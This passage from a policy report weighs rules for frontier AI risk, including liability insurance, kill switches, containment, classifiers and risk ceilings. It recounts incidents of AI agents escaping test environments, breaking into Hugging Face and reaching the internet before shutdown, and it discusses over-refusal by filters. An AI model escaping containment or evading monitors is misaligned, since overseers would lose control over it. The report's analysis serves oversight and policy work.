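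Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that compulsory insurance would correct for developers' optimism. The developers that get furthest ahead are probably those that most underestimate the risks, and a premium makes them pay according to an insurer's estimate instead of their own. His proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for these events up to a cap. It would also be exclusively liable, so victims would not have to work out how to divide the blame between the developer and the company that used the model.

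Trout suggests that a cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers less active without making them more careful, though supporters of pacing might count lower activity as an advantage. In the example, a $200 billion cap would raise the expected payment from $10 million to $20 million a year, still only a fifth of the true expected loss. Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort for risks that nobody else can insure.

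Someone also has to decide which events count. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what makes an "AI incident" eligible for cover. The phrase "easily could have" in Trout's definition would cause many such disputes.

### What nuclear liability law shows

Trout's proposal is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because power companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them. Insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. Congress made operators buy it, added $500 million of government indemnity and capped liability at the total.

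The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each site now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, this second layer adds some $15 billion. It also gives every operator a financial stake in how carefully the others run their plants.

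Five frontier developers could copy this arrangement. After an accident, each would have to pay $3 billion to raise a total of $15 billion, or $40 billion to reach Trout's $200 billion. The largest could probably afford the $3 billion. Private insurers could not easily cover the difference, since $200 billion is 400 times what they provide for a nuclear site.

Price-Anderson has worked for nearly seventy years but has never been severely tested. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, so the second layer has never paid out. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima plant to hold ¥120 billion of cover, but compensation after the 2011 disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, with the state providing the finance. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* concludes from nuclear disasters that only governments can reliably ensure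 full compensation once claims exceed private capacity.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI is loose in other ways. A reactor stays in place, but a thief can copy a model's weights. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws a useful precedent for such theft from nuclear law, under which an operator can be liable if it fails to take adequate security measures. The paper also acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a reactor accident. That uncertainty makes the risk harder to price.

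### Pricing without loss data

A car insurer sets premiums from millions of past claims. For rare disasters, Trout expects insurers to send in engineers and model the causes, as nuclear insurers did. An insurer would break the disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that agents escape a test environment in a given year, a 20% chance that nobody notices in time, and a 1% chance that they then do catastrophic damage. The combined probability is 2 in 10,000, so the premium for $200 billion of cover would have to be at least $40 million. If the last probability were 5%, the minimum premium would be $200 million.

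Testing can inform the first two numbers, but nobody has good evidence for the third. The premium therefore depends on risk evaluation and can be badly wrong. It can also go out of date quickly, because time horizons grow about tenfold during a one-year policy. The insurer would have to reassess the developer with each major model.

Insurance works better than an if-then commitment when a risk evaluation gives an ambiguous result. Under an if-then commitment, the safeguard usually stays off. An insurer would charge more, because insurers add a premium for uncertainty, as Trout notes, and the higher premium gives the developer a reason to pay for a better test.

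Insurers also worry about losses that arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year and will almost never pay more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion bill. The average annual loss is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive a bad year.

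### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers first responded to these problems by withdrawing. Until recently, most business policies covered losses from AI because no clause excluded them. In 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests to fear of systemic, correlated losses.

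In January 2026, ISO, which drafts the general liability forms most American insurers use, introduced standard wording for optional AI exclusions. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined to include almost any trained model that produces content or responses. Lyons points out that a single miscalibrated AI inspection system could pass thousands of identical defective products before anyone noticed. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said that by August more insurers were filing to use the exclusions.

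In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described insurers as split, with no clear standard. A month later, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported a warning from the head of the insurance broker Marsh that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Specialist cover is growing to fill the gap. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability policies with Lloyd's of London underwriters in 2025, and the American start-up AIUC sells insurance for AI agents together with an audit against its own safety standard.

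Lyons compares insurers' treatment of AI to "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then built a large market in dedicated cover. The AI exclusions are therefore better evidence that insurers can't yet price AI risk within general policies than that AI is uninsurable. But dedicated AI policies mostly protect businesses that use AI against ordinary claims, so a working market in insurance for chatbot errors would not show that anyone can insure a developer against a $200 billion disaster.

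### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory cover tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer can check whether a developer secures its model weights and logs its agents' actions, but not easily whether it has trained a model that will deceive people. Compulsory insurance should therefore work best for the same conduct that auditors can check.

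Scholars disagree about how much insurers do to reduce risk in practice. Trout cites some who praise outsourcing regulation to insurers and others who stress its limits. Safety research and lobbying for stricter rules help every insurer, so each has reason to let its competitors pay for them. Customers may also resent advice from their insurer. Trout argues that these obstacles largely disappear for catastrophic risks, because insurers would have to pool their money and would no longer compete.

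His main evidence comes from nuclear power. The industry's own mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company's chief executive did not heed the institute's warnings, it shared them with the board and the regulator, which led to his dismissal. Commentators have judged the institute very effective. But it worked alongside a powerful public regulator, and its members feared that one more accident would ruin them all, so it is unclear how much the insurance contributed.

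In a second favourable example, car insurers fund the crash tests of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and carmakers redesign vehicles to do well in them. However, car insurers can compare test results with real crashes, while an insurer of frontier AI would have very few disasters to compare with its tests.

### Liability law at the end of 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and loss of private property or data. If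 an AI system shut down a hospital, an injured patient could sue under the directive, but the hospital could not use it to recover lost income.

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some cases. An AI developer can use the defence more easily when the science of evaluation is less mature.

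The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that a company's fault led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules, such as the hospital's, therefore still depend largely on national law.

American proposals differ on whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of June 2025 would shield developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI if they published technical details of their models. A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closest to Weil's view, as it proposed strict liability for some injuries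 to people who had not used the model. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### The November lawsuits

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face by hundreds of the company's agents. The lawsuit relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares, rather than on strict liability. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. On this account, a lag in risk evaluation does not excuse OpenAI, because the company already knew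 enough to act and failed to do so.

California is seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, civil penalties, and court orders to change OpenAI's practices. The penalties could be small, depending on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they are $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants, and that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. It would be far larger if the court counted each misled customer instead, as it might. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

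Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, presumably to show a loss that gives them standing to sue. Their case relies on past incidents, possible future harm and warnings from company leaders such as Dario Amodei.

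Other plaintiffs want similar orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that eight states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Florida's original complaint includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

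Such orders lose the main advantage of liability, which is that a court can wait until the harm has happened before it awards damages. A judge who stops a company from training its next model has to decide how dangerous that model would be, using the same incomplete evidence that evaluators have and with less expertise to weigh it.

### The cost in precision and legitimacy

In principle, strict liability is more precise than any rule that applies in advance, because a developer pays only for the harm its model causes, however much compute went into the model. In practice, it misses harms that nobody can trace and covers only a small part of the largest ones.

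Liability can also deter useful work. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* argues that when courts make errors, litigation becomes unpredictable and discourages innovation. Suppose a medical model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits and earn its developer $1 billion. If the developer expects to pay $2 billion in damages, some awarded in error, it will keep the model off the market. The paper suggests that firms that meet safety standards set in advance should sometimes escape liability altogether, but for frontier models, officials often don't know enough to set those standards. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance may also shut out firms with few assets. A university laboratory with a harmless model, for example, might not find an insurer willing to examine it.

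The rationale for strict liability is easy to defend, since a developer that profits from exposing strangers to a risk can hardly object to paying for the resulting harm. That argument doesn't extend as easily to punitive damages for near misses, which would make a company pay billions for a disaster that never happened, based on a disputed estimate.

When two developers take the same careless risk, only the one unlucky enough to cause harm is liable. This gives some force to OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out, although the state alleges much more than bad luck. The wider orders also raise a problem of authority. A judge in San Francisco can properly decide whether OpenAI broke California law, but most people would expect a legislature to decide whether five companies should stop developing frontier AI.

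Compulsory insurance would hand some of that authority to private companies. If a single pool of insurers refused to cover a developer, it would in effect deny the developer a licence, without a vote or public reasons. Trout suggests regulating premiums or letting developers form a mutual insurer, but a mutual owned by existing developers could overcharge a new competitor. Lawmakers could let a rejected developer appeal to a regulator, which would then need its own estimate of the risk.

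## Safeguards required of every model by default

A default safeguard is a protection that every covered model or developer must have, whatever tests show. A regulator can therefore require it even when it can't estimate how dangerous a developer's models are. Typical examples are strong security for model weights and filters for questions about pathogens.

### The case for protecting everything

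Under an if-then commitment, the public bears the risk while evaluators test a model, and continues to bear it if the results are ambiguous. A default safeguard is instead in place from the start, and a developer that wants to remove it has to show that the model doesn't need it. The developer knows its model best and profits from a quick answer, so it has good reason to pay for the tests.

Evaluators also need less evidence of danger to justify requiring a safeguard when it is cheap. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The filter is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1% (10 million divided by 1 billion), so evaluators only have to show that the chance is that high, not that the model can help build a weapon. If engineers cut the filter's cost to $1 million, the break-even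 chance falls to 0.1%.

The simplest default is a fixed set of minimum safeguards that applies to every covered model at all times. A precautionary rule goes further and requires a stronger safeguard unless the developer can rule out the danger. This rule still depends on some testing, but the stronger safeguard applies when the results are ambiguous. Other protections operate outside the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can check what a customer is buying without knowing which model, if any, helped to design it.

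### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Until then, all its models had run under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to stop more skilled attackers, though not governments, from stealing the weights or getting the model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

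Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the relevant capability threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it, so the requirement also applied when tests were inconclusive.

The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic aimed them at extended help with making a weapon and didn't try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It also paid outsiders to look for weaknesses and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this work began when the company's latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet require it. The early start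 matters because safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for a worrying test result before starting won't have them ready when they're needed, even if it ran the test on time.

The precaution did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4 under ASL-2, according to the system card for both models. Someone had to judge that Sonnet 4 was weak enough for that level, and if testers had failed to draw out its full ability, Anthropic would not have applied the stronger safeguards. Taking precautions when test results are ambiguous does not protect against results that are falsely reassuring.

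OpenAI later went further towards requiring safeguards by default. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*, reported that the company was assuming its new models could pose a high risk while it strengthened their cyber defence skills. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches "High" capability to customers until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Assuming that a model could pose a high risk saves the time needed to prove it before applying those safeguards.

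In February 2026, Anthropic judged that ASL-3 had been feasible at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It said the policy had pushed it to build better classifiers and that some other companies had built similar ones. Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them, but nine months later it was still improving them. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, though it has also published figures.

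### What the filters cost

The first classifiers increased the compute needed to run a model by about 23% and the share of requests it refused by 0.38 percentage points, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new version refuses 0.05% of real traffic. It adds about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It needs less compute because a simple probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and concludes that the system gives robust protection against universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many questions.

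For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, a filter that adds 1% to that spending costs $10 million, as in the earlier example. At 23%, the filter would cost $230 million, and the same calculation would justify it only for a model with at least a 23% chance of being dangerous. Making the classifier cheaper therefore strengthened the case for a universal filter more than another ambiguous laboratory trial would have. The 1% excludes the cost of building and updating the filter, which a small developer must spread over fewer customers.

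### OpenAI's containment rules

Misuse filters do little to stop a model that causes trouble before anyone outside the company can use it. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. In August, OpenAI tightened its rules so that a flagged process would stop if staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert was a false alarm, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

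A month later the rule failed. On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff took about two and a half hours from the alert to stop it themselves. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

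Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported OpenAI's October announcement that it would end internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the full arrangement, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) describes it in detail. OpenAI trains frontier models offline and monitors everything they produce, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. These rules apply to a frontier model from the start of training, before anyone has found it dangerous, because OpenAI says researchers can't yet rely on a model's alignment alone to prevent harm.

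A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a person or program deciding to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output stops if the central system goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time taken to decide, and in September most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. The new system should help if the cause was a missing or broken stop function, but much less if it was hesitation.

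The protection is weaker once employees use a model in their ordinary work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, misuse classifiers and monitoring. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI therefore combines fixed minimum safeguards with risk assessment, and evaluation lag can still affect the reviews.

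The default safeguards place a substantial burden on developers. eWeek reports that OpenAI expected monitoring to need about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Offline training also prevents a model that is learning to search the web from practising on the live web. A law requiring all these safeguards of every developer would need a much stronger justification than one requiring only a filter that adds 1% to compute.

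### Guarding the weights

Protecting model weights is one of the best uses of a default requirement, because nobody can undo a theft. If evaluators discover a danger in October, the developer can add a filter that month, but it can't retrieve weights that somebody copied in June.

One of Anthropic's controls under ASL-3 limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying the model would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said they were not yet low enough to provide that time. This kind of control works equally well whether or not the model is dangerous, and it doesn't block any customer's requests.

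A single company may not be able to provide stronger protection. Anthropic cites a RAND report on weight security whose top level, meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A law requiring this level by default today would in effect ban every frontier model.

### Checks on customers and DNA orders

Know-your-customer checks, which banks use against money laundering, require a company to identify its customers before serving them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for wider checks that depend on the risk. For example, a student seeking help with an essay might need only an email address, while a firm that wants to test software for exploitable flaws would have to prove its identity. Microsoft sells mainly to organisations that would pass such checks easily, so it has less to lose by supporting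 them than a company that serves anonymous individuals.

Identity checks make it easier to connect suspicious requests and act on them, but they can't establish what a customer intends, and a malicious employee of a respected laboratory would pass. After release, OpenAI already looks for dangerous patterns across several accounts, which a filter that checks one conversation at a time would miss. Microsoft also wants mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, so it treats customer checks as an addition to evaluation.

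DNA screening works at a later step, when companies that make DNA to order compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and check that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. The check works the same way whether the buyer got help from Claude, a stolen model or a textbook. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, have agreed to screen their orders, but not every supplier belongs. If 19 out of 20 suppliers screen, a determined buyer can still look for the one that doesn't. A modest legal standard for all suppliers would therefore probably do more good than a strict voluntary one for most of them.

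Screeners also have to update their lists as AI improves. Mythos 5.1 mostly failed Anthropic's test of designing fragments that escape screening, but they will need to repeat such tests on later models. Screening does nothing about other routes to harm, such as chemical weapons or attacks on computers.

### A standing ability to shut models down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a covered company to be able to stop its model running, cut off users and suspend particular accounts, whether or not anyone thought the model dangerous. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

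The Homeland Security secretary could use the switch to order a slowdown or shutdown only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding what it is doing from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials can usually determine whether such an event has happened faster than they can determine what a model might be able to do. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but neither step would automatically suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

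The bill's coverage is oddly narrow for a default. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing from covered incidents and applies only to companies that offer the system to others, whereas the July break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI's critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But the unreleased model would probably still fall outside the bill.

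The revenue test creates another gap, because it covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test exempts a new model until the year after it earns that much. Officials could avoid this by treating a family of models as one technology, and the bill lets them update the definitions every year.

The bill was still in committee in late November, though Lieu wants Congress to pass it before January. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave the switch with the companies. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch and check regularly that it works. Regular checks matter because OpenAI didn't discover that its automatic stop didn't work until it needed it. Stan also reports that experts doubt one switch is enough, because large models run in data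 centres around the world, some of which the developer may not control.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't run a classifier on those computers, check who uses the model or switch it off, and users can remove the refusal training. A law that requires these protections of every model therefore bans open weights in practice, but exempting open-weight models leaves out the ones whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

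The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it probably leaves out developers that only publish weights. Rep. Ted Lieu has argued for it by citing break-ins by "advanced closed-weight models", in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Those incidents are a fair reason to start with closed models, but filtering closed models only delays misuse. If open models trail closed ones by eight months, a would-be poisoner whom Claude refuses has to wait at most eight months for an unfiltered model of the same ability. The delay is valuable only if governments use it to improve DNA screening or repair software.

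Some safeguards can still work after a model's weights are published. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists training data filtering as a current practice. A model that was not trained on the relevant papers has less knowledge that a user could extract and misuse, although it may also be less useful to honest biologists. Developers can also offer a model only as a hosted service at first and publish its weights after a fixed delay, during which customers' use may reveal some of its dangers.

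A developer could also earn an exemption by showing that its model is no more capable than those already available for download. Evaluators can make that comparison quickly, and blocking a weaker model would protect nobody. But each exemption depends on earlier releases, so if one developer publishes a dangerous model by mistake, every later developer can cite it as proof that its own model adds no new risk.

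### Blocked researchers

An average refusal rate doesn't show who gets refused. Suppose one request in 1,000 concerns microbiology, and all of the classifier's refusals fall on those requests. An average rate of one in 2,000 would then mean that half of all microbiology questions were refused, and almost no one else would notice. Real refusals are surely less concentrated, but the people most likely to run into a biology filter include vaccine researchers. The 0.05% figure from January 2026 also didn't settle whether filters refuse too much, because Anthropic later had to loosen the biology filter on Claude Fable 5.

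Developers' main answer is vetted access. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to approved defenders through its Daybreak programme and to approved life scientists through its Rosalind model. 日本時事新聞 reports that the latest Rosalind costs three times as much as its predecessor, so even a scientist who passes vetting may be unable to afford it. A well-known university will probably pass more easily than an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a poor country, so vetting shifts research towards institutions that already have the most resources.

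Legislators could reduce this harm by requiring companies to decide on access requests by a deadline, give reasons for refusals, and allow appeals to someone outside the company. None of these rules would require a company to prove that its model is dangerous, or a scientist to prove that the model is safe.

### A floor set for older models

If lawmakers had made ASL-3 a legal minimum in 2025, they would have required weapons filters and protection against theft for released models, because those were the dangers they knew about. These rules would have done nothing to stop a research model attacking Hugging Face from inside a test a year later.

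*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that recent progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially because dangers now appear earlier, during development. OpenAI similarly considered its own Preparedness Framework, written largely in 2023, out of date for models that can hack autonomously. Even minimum safeguards that officials revise every year have to protect against models whose time horizons have grown tenfold since the last revision.

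Officials can set minimum safeguards higher than today's models need, which burdens everyone covered, or revise them often. Frequent revision still requires risk evaluation, because someone has to notice when the old minimum is no longer enough. But evaluators would be checking whether a type of safeguard still works, which attackers and red-teamers can test directly, and existing protections would stay in place meanwhile. OpenAI has suggested requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would partly update itself because the documents would change with the model, but their quality would depend on evaluations that may be late or ambiguous.

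### Precision and legitimacy

Safeguards required of every model burden all the harmless models they cover, so by a simple count of those models they are the least precise rule of all. This matters little when the safeguard is a filter that adds 1% to compute, but a great deal when it adds 20% or bans publishing weights. The risks these safeguards miss are mostly outside their scope, such as unreleased models, foreign suppliers, downloaded weights and dangers that nobody had thought of.

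Default safeguards treat rival developers alike, and an official can't use them to single out one company. But they are harder for small firms to meet. A company with thousands of employees can run 100 security controls, while a start-up of 20 people might need to rent a secure facility from a competitor. Exemptions for weaker models would help if a developer could qualify by comparing its model with others rather than proving it harmless.

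Most of these safeguards are also still voluntary. Anthropic chose when to turn on ASL-3, and OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models. A law would give such choices proper authority, but it would also have to specify who can order a shutdown. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier object that current proposals leave dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off, and when they would be justified. The House bill gives this power to the Homeland Security secretary, who could act before any court has heard the company. Acting that quickly is easy to defend while a model is attacking a hospital, but less so if the hospital runs on the same model, which is why the bill tells officials to consider harm to critical infrastructure and a switch to an earlier version.

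## The case for keeping risk assessment in charge

Filters, caps on research compute and shutdown switches lower risk indirectly. Some people argue that a government should regulate the risk itself, and safety-case-based pacing is the main design for doing so. Before deploying a new model, a developer must present a safety case that persuades outside auditors the model won't do harm or escape human control. A developer that fails must stop development until it has answered the auditors' objections. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the usual roles. The developer prepares the case ahead of a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide.

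Governments already regulate other dangerous industries by assessing risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a think-tank report, looks at nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, where government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable and firms have to show that their products are safe enough. A medicine's approval depends on that evidence, not on whether its maker spent less than 15% of its budget on research.

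### What a cap can't reward

Suppose two developers both keep to a 15% cap on capabilities R&D. One uses the cheapest training method. The other uses a method that takes ten times as much compute but keeps the model's reasoning readable, so staff can spot any plan to deceive them. Because the cap is the same for both, the careful developer falls behind. Under a limit on risk, the careful developer could continue while the other had to stop.

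Lifland and colleagues accept this argument, although they designed several of the blunter limits. They expect a risk limit to give companies a reason to agree to use safer algorithms even if they are a tenth as efficient, to pay for expensive monitoring, and to name in advance a person who can withdraw a misbehaving model. Under a risk limit, a company with a strong safety case could also build a better model and use it for safety research, whereas a cap would slow that research along with everything else.

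### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues call a maximum-risk threshold their best guess at the ideal regime, provided that a government can run it well. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them as much access to each company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the existential risk (the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control) that the company's whole operation will create over a coming period. The weighted average of these estimates, using the same weights for every company, would have to stay below a ceiling.

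Their example of a ceiling is 1% a month. They suppose that companies at full speed would take 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover on the way. They think regulation could cut that to around 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. If three companies each create a constant, independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the total is

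1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%.

By the same formula, a 75% total means about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would require each company to cut its risk by three fifths.

The total risk depends heavily on how long the period lasts. If companies met the ceiling partly by slowing down, and the period grew from 18 months to 30, then 1% a month would add up to about 60%. The government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. A risk budget for the whole period might work better, since a monthly ceiling doesn't reward a company for getting through the dangerous stage sooner.

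Lifland and colleagues admit that a risk limit of 1% a month is enormously high. It works out to about one in 73,000 per hour, whereas American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. They still expect companies to find the limit extremely hard to meet. A company might need a plan for a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, and assessors would need to be confident that the company would follow it.

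The verdict could also depend on who the assessors are. If three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.3%, 0.8% and 4%, the average is 1.7% and the company has to change course. If the government replaced the most pessimistic assessor with another who said 0.8%, the average would fall to about 0.6% and the company could continue.

### Blocking internal use until someone has assessed the model

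According to elifland and romeo, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, would focus on blocking companies from starting to use a new model in their own work, mostly within a regime based on risk assessment.

Acting that early makes sense because a developer's researchers can use a new model to build its successor long before the public sees it. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release is a mistake unless the company also delays development and internal use. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months. If staff use a model while it undergoes release tests, the company may have built the next one by the time the results arrive.

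Anthropic adopted a fixed delay on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at more capable models (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Safety and security staff can use it immediately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with a delay of 60 to 90 days. Under a 14-day delay, researchers must wait to use even a harmless model, and they can start using a dangerous one on day 15. Blocking the research until someone has assessed the model avoids both errors, as long as the assessment is right.

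Such a block also means that a late evaluation delays the developer, whereas under an if-then commitment it exposes the public to risk. This is probably the best answer to the claim that rules can't rest on late assessments. But if assessors insisted on a nine-month laboratory trial for every model, the block would slow research about as much as the nine-month delay that Lifland and colleagues propose, and it would lose most of its advantage of letting safe work proceed.

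### The judgements inside every other rule

Supporters of risk assessment also point out that nobody can write the alternative rules without it, because someone has to choose each number and decide when to change it. How often they have to make these decisions varies widely.

| Rule | What someone has to judge | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | How much training compute makes a model worth regulating | Every year or two; for single models only when someone seeks an exception |
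| Cap on research compute | How much delay is worth having, and which cap would produce it | At the start, then every few months for the industry as a whole |
| Delay on internal use | How long models should wait, and which models the rule covers | The length every year or so; coverage for each model under some versions |
| Standard of care | Which precautions were worth their cost | After each accident that reaches a court |
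| Insurance premium | How likely a loss is and how large it could be | For each major model |
| Minimum safeguards | Which protections every model needs, and whether they still work | About once a year; for single models only if they seek exemption |

A legislature that sets a compute threshold has to judge what models of a given size can do, and judge again as training becomes more efficient, but it doesn't have to assess each new model. When a developer asks the European Commission for an exception, officials only have to compare the developer's model with the most advanced ones.

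The 15% cap rests on Dean and Larsen's rough estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, and on a judgement that such a delay is worth the lost research. To adjust the cap later, officials would need to know how fast models in general were improving. Auditors would classify individual research projects by their purpose, not their danger.

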